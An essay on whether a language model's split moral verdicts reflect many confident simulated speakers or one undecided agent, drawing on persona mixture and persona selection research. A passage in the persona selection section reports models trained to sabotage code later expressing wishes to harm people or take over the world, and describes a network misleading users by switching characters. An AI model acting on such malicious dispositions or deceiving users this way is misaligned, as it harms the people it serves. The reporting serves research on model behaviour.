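# Many confident speakers or one uncertain agent: what a language model's varying moral verdicts can reveal

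## Why answers to one question fit both accounts

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not always give the same answer to the same question. If someone asks a model in two separate conversations, using exactly the same words, whether it is permissible to break a promise to a dying friend, it may answer "permissible" the first time and "impermissible" the second. Over a hundred conversations, the verdicts might split 59 to 41. Researchers who study the moral views of language models routinely collect such splits and often treat them as a measure of how unsure the model is.

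A language model learns from text by a very large number of people and can write in the manner of many of them. The 59–41 split could therefore come from different simulated people who disagree with one another, though each is sure of an answer. It could also come from one agent that has not made up its mind. A third view holds that these are two descriptions of the same behaviour, with nothing further to find out. By elementary probability, the split alone fits both accounts exactly, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

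### From token probabilities to a verdict

A language model takes in text and computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model, and repeats. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At 1 the program uses the probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely token.

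Many strings of tokens express the same verdict ("Yes, that's fine", "I think it is permissible"), so the probability of a verdict is the sum of the probabilities of all those strings. If the model writes out reasoning before it answers, the sum also includes every possible piece of reasoning.

A run is one conversation generated from a fresh start. Separate runs share only the prompt. Each uses new random draws, and no text from earlier runs can influence it. The share of runs that end in a given verdict is its verdict frequency, which approaches the model's probability of giving that verdict as the number of runs grows. This randomness doesn't favour the undecided-agent account, because a random draw can determine which confident speaker answers just as well as it can determine what an undecided agent says.

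### The two accounts, stated exactly

The speaker mixture consists of simulated respondents, where speaker z has a fixed weight w(z) and the weights add up to 1. In each run, speaker z appears with probability w(z) and, if it appears, says "permissible" with probability q(z). The speakers count as confident because every q(z) is near 0 or 1.

The account with a single uncertain agent has only one parameter, the probability p that the agent says "permissible". The same agent answers in every run, and p is well away from 0 and 1.

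The example used from here on has two speakers, A and B, with weights 0.6 and 0.4. On each of three related dilemmas, A says "permissible" with probability 0.95 and B with probability 0.05. The frequency of "permissible" on any one dilemma is therefore 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.57 + 0.02 = 0.59. The rival account has a single agent that says "permissible" with probability 0.59 on each dilemma, independently each time.

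In human groups, the corresponding difference is easy to measure. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, analyzed 54,827 verdicts on 135 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For each dilemma, they computed controversy, the share of verdicts on the minority side, and separately the certainty of each side, the share of its comments that sounded sure. When the minority was smaller than about 30%, the majority was usually more certain. Near an even split, either side could be more certain. So a 59–41 split among people doesn't show how sure anyone is, and Chen and colleagues could find that out only because every verdict came with an author and a comment.

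### What one answer per run can reveal

Suppose that each run contains one question with two possible verdicts. Under the speaker mixture, the probability that a run ends in "permissible" is the weighted average of the speakers' probabilities:

P(permissible) = Σ w(z) q(z)

We call this average m. Because runs are independent, a particular series of n verdicts, k of them "permissible", has probability mᵏ(1 − m)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Under the single uncertain agent, the same series has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If p equals m, the two probabilities are equal for every series of any length. The weights and the individual q(z) affect the first probability only through m.

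The converse also holds. For any p, there is a pair of confident speakers that matches it. Suppose one says "permissible" with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε, where ε is small and no larger than p or 1 − p. If the first speaker has weight (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε), the average is exactly p. With p = 0.59 and ε = 0.05, the weight is 0.54/0.90 = 0.6, as in the running example. With ε = 0, the weight is 0.59.

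For someone who weighs evidence by Bayes's rule the consequence is stark. The data are equally probable under both accounts, so whatever odds this person gave the speaker mixture before the first run, the odds are the same after the millionth. (This assumes that the version of each account under test predicts the same frequency. Someone who expected confident speakers to split evenly would learn something from 59–41, but only about the weights.)

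*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related problem with coins. A well-calibrated forecaster may give heads a 50% chance because the coin is fair, or because it is one of two coins with opposite biases and the forecaster cannot tell which. One flip per coin cannot distinguish these cases. The paper's remedy is to collect two responses to the same input, since the first flip helps predict the second only if the coin is biased.

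### Too few samples, or the wrong kind

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives the usual formal definition, which is that different values of the quantity must always produce different distributions of the data. The speaker mixture is not identifiable from single answers, because two speakers have three unknowns (one weight and two probabilities) and the data supply only one number.

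This problem differs from having too few runs. The standard error on a frequency of 0.59 is about 0.05 with 100 runs, 0.005 with 10,000, and 0.0005 with a million, but the extra runs only make the estimate of the average more precise. In 1949 the economist Tjalling Koopmans separated the two problems by supposing that the investigator already knows the probability distribution of the observations perfectly, and then asking what remains unknown. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, writes that more data do not solve an identification problem, though better data may.

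Extra assumptions can also supply the missing information, as *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) notes for mixtures in general. If an analyst assumes that the speakers' probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, a frequency of 0.59 yields a weight of 0.6, but the analyst has then assumed that the speakers are confident without inferring it from the answers.

Manski is sceptical of using Occam's razor to choose between hypotheses that fit the data equally well. He knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more often true, and he argues that someone with a decision to make need not pick just one. That seems right here. The single-agent account is simpler, with one number in place of three, but we need not prefer it for that reason, at least until somebody collects data for which the accounts make different predictions.

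Better data would mean several answers from the same speaker. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) gives the count for speakers who each keep one probability across questions. If every respondent answers N times, the data supply N independent statistics, while G speakers have 2G − 1 unknowns, so recovering them requires 2G − 1 ≤ N. One answer per run is enough for one speaker and no more. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, proved that 2G − 1 answers per group suffice for any mixture of G components, and that one fewer is sometimes not enough. For two speakers the number is three, which is why the running example has three dilemmas. (Merely detecting that answers within a run go together takes two.)

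How answers are grouped can matter more than how many there are. *Mixtures of Experts Models* includes a simulation of 500 answers from two hidden groups, one whose members say yes with probability 0.27 and one whose members say yes with probability 0.82. When 100 respondents gave five answers each, the estimates of these probabilities clustered around the true values. When 250 respondents gave two each, the estimates spread out along a curve of pairs of wrong values that fitted the data just as well.

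### MoralChoice and its entropy measure

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) did more than any other survey to set the pattern for this kind of measurement. It introduced MoralChoice, a set of short scenarios with two possible actions each. In 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better (stop for a pedestrian, or accelerate). In 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, neither action is clearly better, as when a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life. The survey tested 28 models from seven companies, ranging from a Google model with 80 million parameters to GPT-4.

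They used three phrasings of each question and both orders of the two actions, which makes six question forms. On high-ambiguity scenarios they drew ten responses per form at temperature 1, so 60 runs per scenario. The share of responses that favour an action estimates what they call its action likelihood. To express how evenly the responses divide they used entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

where the sum runs over the actions a. In bits (logarithms to base 2) it is 0 when every run agrees and 1 for an even split. An 80–20 split gives about 0.7, which was the average for the most decided models on high-ambiguity scenarios, GPT-4 among them. Most of the others came out higher, and Scherrer and colleagues described them as uncertain.

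The verdicts in the running example have an entropy of 0.98 bits, close to the maximum. This value is the same under both accounts because entropy depends only on the verdict frequency. The table lists five sets of respondents that all produce a frequency of 0.59 and an entropy of 0.98 bits. The last column shows the average entropy of the individual respondents, which a measure of their doubt would need to capture.

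| Who answers | Weights | Probability of "permissible" | Average entropy within a respondent (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One uncertain agent | 1 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Two hesitant speakers | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.70, 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Two confident speakers and a waverer | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Two confident speakers (running example) | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Two speakers with no doubt at all | 0.59, 0.41 | 1, 0 | 0 |

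Total entropy is the average entropy within respondents plus a term for the disagreement between them. In the running example, these are 0.29 and 0.69. Scherrer and colleagues apply this decomposition to question forms, reporting the average entropy within a form and, separately, how far the forms diverge from one another. This lets them distinguish a model whose answers vary within every phrasing from one that answers each phrasing consistently but gives different answers to different phrasings. They can do this because they chose and recorded the form used in each run. The same can't be done for speakers, because there is no record of which speaker, if any, produced each answer.

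Scherrer and colleagues said explicitly that they did not treat the models as simulators of human agents, so their survey does not test the speaker mixture. It could not have done so, because they reset the context for every question. This keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones but leaves only one answer per run. Basse and Bojinov discuss this situation as the fixed margins problem, where knowing how often each of two events happens does not, in general, reveal how often they happen together. Scherrer and colleagues list the reset as a limitation for a different reason, which is that real users ask questions in sequence.

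In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 302 of the high-ambiguity scenarios to 22 models, again with 60 samples each in isolated sessions, and found that newer releases from most providers were more decisive than the 2023 models, usually in favour of keeping the moral rule. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports how often a model's answer matched when researchers sent an identical prompt again days or weeks later. The answers matched 98.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97.5% for a Claude Haiku model and 85.6% for a model named Luna. When a model's answers to a question split 59–41, two runs agree only 52% of the time, so at most about 5% of the Haiku answers could come from questions split that evenly, against up to 30% for Luna. The puzzle therefore concerns a minority of questions, and more of them for some models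 than for others. Repeat agreement doesn't help solve it, because it too depends only on how often the model gives each verdict.

### Reading a split as doubt

Researchers still treat entropy as uncertainty when they study models newer than those of 2023. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measures model uncertainty by a rescaled entropy of repeated verdicts, with averages from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) took many of their questions from MoralChoice and asked each question five times. They recorded the most common answer as the model's belief and used entropy to measure its uncertainty. On a question that splits 59–41, five runs would produce a majority for the less common answer, "impermissible", about one time in three.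 If the split comes from confident speakers who disagree, the recorded "belief" belongs to whichever speaker appeared most often in those five runs.

With factual questions, the same habit leads to errors that someone can check. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a question about how many levels a game has. Both 256 and 21 are valid answers, depending on what counts as a level. An error predictor trained on semantic entropy, which MoralChoice's entropy corresponds to, gave a 73.8% chance of a wrong answer because the responses varied. Moral dilemmas rarely have an answer key, so a similar mistake would be much harder to notice.

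For a person who wants advice, the two accounts predict different conversations. Someone who takes 59–41 as doubt will expect the model to hedge, or perhaps to welcome a middle course where the question offers one. If the speaker mixture is right, about 41 users in 100 get a firm "impermissible" and the rest get an equally firm "permissible", with no sign that other users heard the opposite. People respond to information about how divided others are and how certain each side is, but a verdict frequency shows only the division. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues with 2,159 participants, 15.9% of judgments weakened after people saw how divided others were, against 5.3% in the control group. When participants instead saw how certain each side was, greater certainty on a side was associated with movement towards it.

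## The case for many confident speakers

To build a chatbot, developers first train a network to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. They then train it to follow instructions and act as an assistant, a stage called post-training or instruction tuning. The argument for the speaker mixture rests on the first stage. The writers of the text disagree about whether someone may break a promise to a dying friend, and the data has no labels recording who holds which view. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, puts the number of writers in the hundreds of millions and argues that base models internalize a "mixture of voices". On this view, a model can predict such text well only by averaging over the people who might have written it.

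### The author-mixture formula

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the average as an integral:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The context c is all the text so far. For a moral question, it includes the dilemma and anything that hints at who is about to answer, such as the layout of a forum or the tone of an earlier comment. The next utterance is u, and z is an author in a particular state, including their emotions, beliefs and goals. The probability that z is writing, given the context, is p(z | c), and the probability that z would write u in that context is p(u | c, z). The integral adds up the product of these two probabilities over all possible authors.

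For the verdict "permissible" and only two authors, the integral reduces to the earlier sum Σ w(z) q(z), where w(z) is now p(z | c). The weights therefore depend on the context and shift as a conversation grows. In the running example, speaker A starts with weight 0.6. If the first verdict is "permissible", Bayes's rule raises A's weight to 0.57/0.59, or about 0.97, because A is much more likely than B to give that verdict.

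The formula is the law of total probability, so it would hold for text by any set of authors. The empirical claim is that a trained model's output comes close to the left-hand side, and the training objective is the reason to expect this. The loss on each token in the training text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Suppose the verdict is "permissible" in 59% of the passages that follow some context. A model that gives this verdict a probability of 0.59 has an average loss of 0.98 bits on it. A model that gives it 0.95 has an average loss of 1.82 bits, because its loss is high on the other 41% of passages. Without a clue about the author, 0.59 is the best possible prediction. But if the context reveals whether A or B is writing, the average loss can fall to 0.29 bits.

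So training favours a model that reproduces the split when the author is unknown and infers the author when the text gives clues. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives a similar reason to expect models to learn about speakers. It defines a persona as the characteristics, such as values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. The same person may write formally at work and casually to friends, but their values stay consistent, and that consistency makes their text easier to predict.

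### From simulators to superpositions

Much of the vocabulary comes from "Simulators", an essay that a writer using the name janus published online in September 2022. It distinguishes the simulator (the trained model) from the simulacra (the characters and other things in the text the model generates). janus compares the model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student does in an exam, but if the student fails, we attribute the failure to the student, not to the laws. Similarly, a verdict on the promise would belong to a simulacrum, and another simulacrum from the same model could hold the opposite view.

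Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, supports a similar position with a toy experiment. Three kinds of author, in equal numbers, write an imaginary encyclopedia. The first kind believes one set of statements, the second believes a different set, and the third believes both sets even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author, and the articles don't indicate which kind. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network on them. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third. A linear classifier could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first kind, the network produced that kind of text 89% of the time.

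The articles contradict one another, so Andreas concludes that only the individual agents being modelled have beliefs, and that we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to have any. Real models are messier. Andreas cites a test of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, while a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained any facts about the questions. This is what we would expect from the formula if the prompts changed p(z | c), although 42% of the answers were still wrong with the Professor Smith prompt.

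Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, developed janus's idea for chatbots. They compare a chatbot to an improviser, whose character takes shape during the scene. They think comparing it to an actor with a script is misleading, since the actor knows the part in advance. At each point, many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out. They call this a superposition of simulacra. The term comes from quantum physics, but they define it as "a distribution over all possible simulacra", which is p(z | c) in the notation above. Their main illustration is a game of 20 questions in which the chatbot never settles on an object. They take no position on whether the model represents simulacra internally.

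### Two versions of the claim

The view has a literal version and a distributional one. In the literal version, something picks a speaker before the answer begins, and that speaker then answers. Kang and colleagues explain their formula this way, saying to first sample z and then generate an utterance from z. In the distributional version, the model outputs the average over speakers without picking one, and the only random choice is the sampling program's draw of a token. Andreas writes that the model "does not begin with a commitment to any specific set of beliefs", and Shanahan and colleagues agree.

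The two versions give every finished conversation the same probability. In the running example, the literal version gives a run a probability of 0.6 × 0.95² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.5425 of answering "permissible" to two of the three dilemmas. On the distributional version, the first verdict is "permissible" with probability 0.59. Once that verdict is in the context, A's weight rises to about 0.97, so the second verdict is "permissible" with probability 0.9195. The product is again 0.5425. We therefore can't tell the two versions apart from transcripts, however many we collect.

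The distributional version seems much easier to defend, and I suspect it is what most proponents mean. Even Kang and colleagues lean towards it when they discuss two runs that start from the same short description and then invent incompatible details about the speaker. They don't count this as an error, because the description fitted many people and each run narrowed it differently. They add that a newly invented trait is not stored in the earlier text or the model's activations, so an experimenter who wants later answers to agree with it has to keep it in the context.

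This leaves "confident speakers" with a weaker meaning. Before the first token of a verdict, there may be no speaker, only a set of possible continuations in which different people are sure of different things. The remaining prediction is that once a verdict is in the text, the rest of the conversation will read as though someone who firmly holds that view wrote it.

### Persona mixture models

Kang and colleagues call a model whose output matches the formula a persona mixture model, and they argue that base models come close to being one. They compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five collections of dialogue: Reddit threads, two sets of chats between people and AI systems (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat), and two sets of conversations between people carrying out a task (MultiWOZ and DialOp). For each context, each model wrote a human participant's next turn eight times.

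Their main measure is perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is for a model. A perplexity of 13 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 13 equally likely tokens. If a model has learned the distribution of human replies, real replies and its own come from the same distribution, so their perplexities should be about equal. The table gives the results for the two versions of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model.

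| Dialogue collection | Base model, human text | Base model, own text | Post-trained model, human text | Post-trained model, own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 13.3 | 21.2 | 86.0 | 3.3 |
| WildChat | 3.8 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 3.4 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 2.0 |
| MultiWOZ | 5.0 | 5.7 | 72.2 | 2.7 |
| DialOp | 11.9 | 10.3 | 144.0 | 4.5 |

On Reddit, the post-trained model's perplexity is about 26 times higher for human comments than for its own. Measured by variety in meaning, its eight replies to a context amounted to roughly 3.3 distinct replies, compared with 6.3 for the base model. Across the six pairs with full results, human text had lower perplexity under the base model than under its post-trained partner in all 30 comparisons.

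Kang and colleagues describe the base models as showing "near-parity" between human text and their own, which seems generous. In 26 of the 30 cases, a base model's own text scored as more surprising than human text, by a factor of up to 2.5. This suggests that base models spread probability over a wider range of replies than people actually write. If the same held for moral verdicts, a base model's split could overstate how much the people who wrote its training text disagree. Post-trained models also differ a lot from one another. The instruction-tuned Mistral-24B, for example, scored 13.4 on human Reddit comments and 10.4 on its own, closer to parity than its base version.

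These experiments support the claim that base models approximate p(u | c), the left-hand side of the formula, but they don't test the right-hand side. Each comparison scores a single turn per context, and a model could match the distribution of single turns without having anything inside it that corresponds to a speaker. The dialogues also weren't chosen for moral content.

A test on opinion questions is somewhat closer to the case of moral verdicts. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) used 59 questions about economics from a US survey, each with four possible answers. Three base models and their post-trained versions replied in free text, both as an unspecified member of the public and as a member of each of six groups, such as Republicans or Protestants. The researchers compared the models' spread of answers with the human one, using a measure that penalises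 answers more the further they fall from the right place on the scale. The base models' average errors were between 0.42 and 0.46. The post-trained models' errors were between 0.57 and 0.70, even though the researchers had raised their temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. Giving all four answers equal shares would have produced an error of 0.58, so two of the three post-trained models did worse than that and the third barely better.

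The base models also kept some of the structure of human disagreement. Groups that were far apart in the survey tended to be far apart in the models' answers, though the differences were only about 70% as large. I think this is better evidence for a speaker mixture than the perplexities, because it shows answers changing with the speaker in roughly the right way. But on a stricter measure, which ignores how close a wrong answer is, the base models beat equal shares in only 11 of 21 comparisons.

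### What instruction tuning does to the mixture

The main objection is that people mostly put moral questions to assistants, while the evidence above applies best to base models. Kang and colleagues make this point themselves. They say instruction tuning aims for a consistent "voice" and substantially similar responses to the same prompt. In the formula, the personality part of z then largely stops depending on the context. Shanahan and colleagues likewise limit their argument to base models and call the effect of fine-tuning on it "unclear".

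Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the mathematics of one common kind of post-training, which rewards good responses while penalising departures from the base model. The ideal result multiplies the base model's probability of each response y to a prompt x by an exponential of its reward r, and then rescales:

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x) exp(β r(x, y))

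A larger β means a weaker penalty for departing from the base model. Suppose the base model splits 59–41 in favor of "permissible", "permissible" earns a reward 0.3 higher than "impermissible", and β is 10. The odds of "permissible" then rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, and the split becomes 97–3. If the two verdicts earn the same reward, the exponentials cancel and the split stays at 59–41.

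Defenders of the speaker mixture can therefore reply that where an assistant still splits 59–41, perhaps its training never favoured either verdict and the disagreement among the original authors remains unchanged. This reply is coherent, but training that produced one undecided assistant could also lead to the same split. According to Grief-Albert and colleagues, post-training may steer the model towards a single assistant character (the persona selection model), or it may only make outputs less varied, without organising them around personas.

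Experiments by Dierking and colleagues suggest that post-training can do more than change how much weight each speaker gets. They used ordinary supervised training to push models towards one side of cultural-value questions, such as individualism over collectivism, and the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. If the other speakers had only become rare, telling the models to answer from the opposing side should have brought them back. This worked at first but less often as training continued, mostly because the models could no longer recognise which answer belonged to the opposing side. Extra training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability. The training was deliberately one-sided, so the experiments show what strong pressure can do, not what has happened to any particular commercial assistant.

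*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures the distance between the distribution of a model's repeated answers and a target distribution, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Instruction tuning increased the average distance by 0.15 for a Llama model, 0.26 for a Mistral model and 0.34 for a Qwen model. The base models were not reliable either, and all of them failed on both targets with five options. This is a reason not to read even a base model's verdict frequencies as exact speaker weights. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that moral distinctions already appear in the internal states of seven base models, and that post-training selectively rearranges them without creating them. An assistant's moral concepts may therefore come from many authors, but this doesn't mean that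 its verdicts come from many speakers.

On balance, the speaker mixture looks like a good approximate description of a base model and a much less secure one of an assistant.

### Authors who are undecided

Even for base models, the formula doesn't require the speakers to be confident. Some people who write about a promise to a dying friend haven't made up their minds, and for them the probability of "permissible" may be far from 0 or 1. The third kind of author in Andreas's encyclopedia, who believes contradictory statements, is an extreme case. The formula can also describe a mixture of hesitant authors, so evidence for it is not yet evidence that the speakers are confident.

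The account can make predictions only if its speakers last longer than one answer. Kang and colleagues include passing emotions and beliefs in z, so a person who leans one way on Monday and the other on Tuesday could count as two values of z, each a confident speaker. Dividing people this finely would remove hesitant authors by definition, but any split in verdicts would then count as a mixture of confident speakers, and the account would no longer predict anything. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* defines speakers in a way that makes them last. Under that definition, an author whose lasting values don't settle the question counts as undecided.

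The number of such authors in the training text is an empirical question. I suspect confident ones are over-represented, because people without an opinion have less reason to write one down. Undecided people who do write often explain why a moral question is hard instead of choosing a side, and a survey that counts only "permissible" and "impermissible" cannot record that answer.

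## The case for one uncertain agent

People who ask a language model for moral advice usually talk to an assistant, which developers train to behave as one character. If that character is unsure about the promise to a dying friend, its verdicts may split 59–41 even if no other character is speaking.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the theory behind this view. They argue that post-training refines the beliefs, goals and preferences of the Assistant, one of the many characters that the network has learned to simulate. Like Andreas, they are more willing to attribute beliefs to a character than to the network, which they compare to the author of a story.

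Their evidence from generalisation comes from models that change in broader ways when developers train them on something narrow. The theory predicts that training a model to give reply y to prompt x will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x. After researchers trained models to slip security holes into code, the models expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. This didn't happen when the prompts in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, since writing bad code on request isn't a sign of malice. A model trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States has 38 states, as someone in the 19th century might have.

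The speaker mixture predicts these results too. If training on sabotaged code gives malicious speakers more weight, everything else that malicious speakers do becomes more common. Marks and colleagues describe the mechanism in similar terms, with training raising the weight of some hypotheses about the Assistant and lowering the weight of others. Several hypotheses may survive, and they may differ about promises. (The results were also known before the theory had its name. If the training had produced only a careless programmer, that would have fitted as well, because most people who write insecure code mean no harm.)

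One of their awkward cases shows what leftover disagreement might look like. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then said it was correct and apologised. Their best guess is that the network fails to combine two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, one who says "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions and one who knows arithmetic.

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from the Assistant. On the operating system view, the network only runs the simulation and every goal belongs to a character. On the shoggoth view, the network has goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. On the router view, which lies between these two, a simple mechanism selects a character to suit the situation. Their example is a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020.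 If developers train the network to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could switch from Alice to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. This would mislead users even though neither character lies. Doubt could arise the same way if a router sent the promise question to speaker A in some runs and to speaker B in others.

In one experiment, the Assistant's preferences affected text written in the user's voice. In an unfinished message, the user said they would give the Assistant a probability puzzle if a coin landed heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. This suggests that post-training can instil a preference that affects more than the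 Assistant's own turns, though Marks and colleagues think that most of the views above can explain the result.

### Beliefs as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationism, a philosophical position, supports the single agent without relying on any theory of training. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that, for Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that makes sense as rational given those beliefs and desires. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses a version on which a system has such attitudes if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. No particular internal state has to correspond to each belief. Defenders compare beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist if the best theory of geology needs them.

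On this view, an assistant is undecided if it calls the promise a hard case, gives reasons on both sides, its verdicts split 59–41, and doubt best explains everything it does. The split alone isn't enough, since a weighted coin can land heads 59% of the time without having an opinion about heads. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, points out that a system can be perfectly predictable without believing anything, and that its behaviour must also fit the pattern of an agent acting sensibly on what it believes. An undecided agent should also, for example, ask for missing facts or change its verdict more readily when it hears a good argument.

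Philosophers disagree about how far to take this. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that methods that look for beliefs in a network's internal features are too fragile, and want to ground claims about beliefs in behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. DeVita objects that interpretationism gives coherent stories about AI systems but credits them with too many mental states.

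In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers instead uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether they are real beliefs. A quasi-doubt would be enough for the question here. But Chalmers also argues that the thing we talk to is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. If so, a hundred runs involve a hundred entities, and a 59–41 split among them looks more like disagreement than doubt. A defender of the single agent can reply that every run begins with the same character in the same state, like a person who wakes each morning with no memory of the day before. Whether that character is undecided then depends on how the verdict is produced within each run.

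### Three kinds of uncertain agent

An agent that *decides afresh* makes a new choice at every question, so its verdict on one dilemma reveals nothing about its verdict on the next. An agent that *settles* starts each run undecided, then picks a side and keeps it until the run ends. An agent that *hedges* weighs the rival views each time and gives an answer that reflects both, either by qualifying its verdict or by choosing a middle option when there is one.

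The table applies these definitions to the three related dilemmas in the running example. The settling agent leans towards "permissible" with probability 0.6 and then departs from its chosen side 5% of the time.

| Who answers | Frequency of "permissible" on one dilemma | Same verdict on all three dilemmas in a run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that decides afresh | 59% | 27% |
| Agent that settles | 59% | 86% |
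| Agent that hedges, forced to choose, no randomness | 100% | 100% |
| Two confident speakers | 59% | 86% |

The settling agent produces the same figures as two confident speakers, so counting verdicts cannot distinguish them, even with many questions in each run. The agent that decides afresh is much easier to distinguish from either.

The hedging agent does not easily produce a split, even though it is the most natural picture of a thoughtful person in doubt. If it finds "permissible" slightly better supported and has to pick a side, it will pick "permissible" every time. Rules for acting under moral uncertainty weigh considerations differently, but most would give the same answer to the same question. A 59–41 split requires something to vary between runs, such as the reasoning that the model writes before its verdict. An uneven split is therefore weak evidence for this kind of doubt.

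### How an undecided agent can sound certain

There are well-known ways for an agent in doubt to act as if it were sure. This is a reply to a defender of the speaker mixture who might argue that many of the answers sound firm, whereas an undecided agent would sound undecided.

*Probability matching* means choosing each option as often as one thinks it is right. Suppose a lamp turns green 59% of the time. Someone who always guesses green is right 59% of the time, while someone who randomly guesses green 59% of the time is right only about 52% of the time (0.59² + 0.41²). People often match anyway. A language model does something similar at temperature 1. If the network's probability for "permissible" happened to equal the Assistant's confidence in that verdict, the model would answer "permissible" at a rate equal to that confidence.

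William Thompson proposed *Thompson sampling* in 1933 for choosing between two medical treatments. The agent keeps a probability for each hypothesis, draws one hypothesis according to those probabilities, and acts as though it were true. It then observes the result, updates the probabilities and draws again. A moral version might give probability 0.6 to speaker A's outlook and 0.4 to speaker B's. Each time, it draws one outlook and answers as that speaker would, so "permissible" comes up 59% of the time and every answer is firm. The agent decides afresh if it draws an outlook for each question, and settles on one outlook if it draws only once per run.

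So confident wording can't rule out a single uncertain agent. But Thompson sampling is a good policy because acting on a wrong hypothesis brings feedback that corrects it. Nobody tells the Assistant afterwards whether breaking the promise was permissible, so it lacks this reason to answer as a Thompson sampler would.

### How often verdicts repeat

The largest of the 2026 stability studies, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum and asked four models for a verdict three times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of the dilemmas, and DeepSeek V3 on 86.6%. The temperature was only 0.4, so a 59–41 split at temperature 1 would become about 71–29 if the verdict is a single token. Three runs would still disagree 61% of the time, so at most about 6% of the dilemmas could have been split that evenly for GPT-4.1,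 and about 22% for DeepSeek.

Sauter and Schirmer found that models also tend to be decisive on each scenario taken separately. An average across scenarios can hide this, because a model that gives "yes" a probability near 1 on half the scenarios and near 0 on the other half averages about 0.5. A mixture of two opposed speakers with fixed weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would give split answers on every scenario where the speakers disagree, so the finding counts against that kind of mixture. It fits one character with definite views, but it also fits a mixture in which one speaker has nearly all the weight and is decided on most scenarios.

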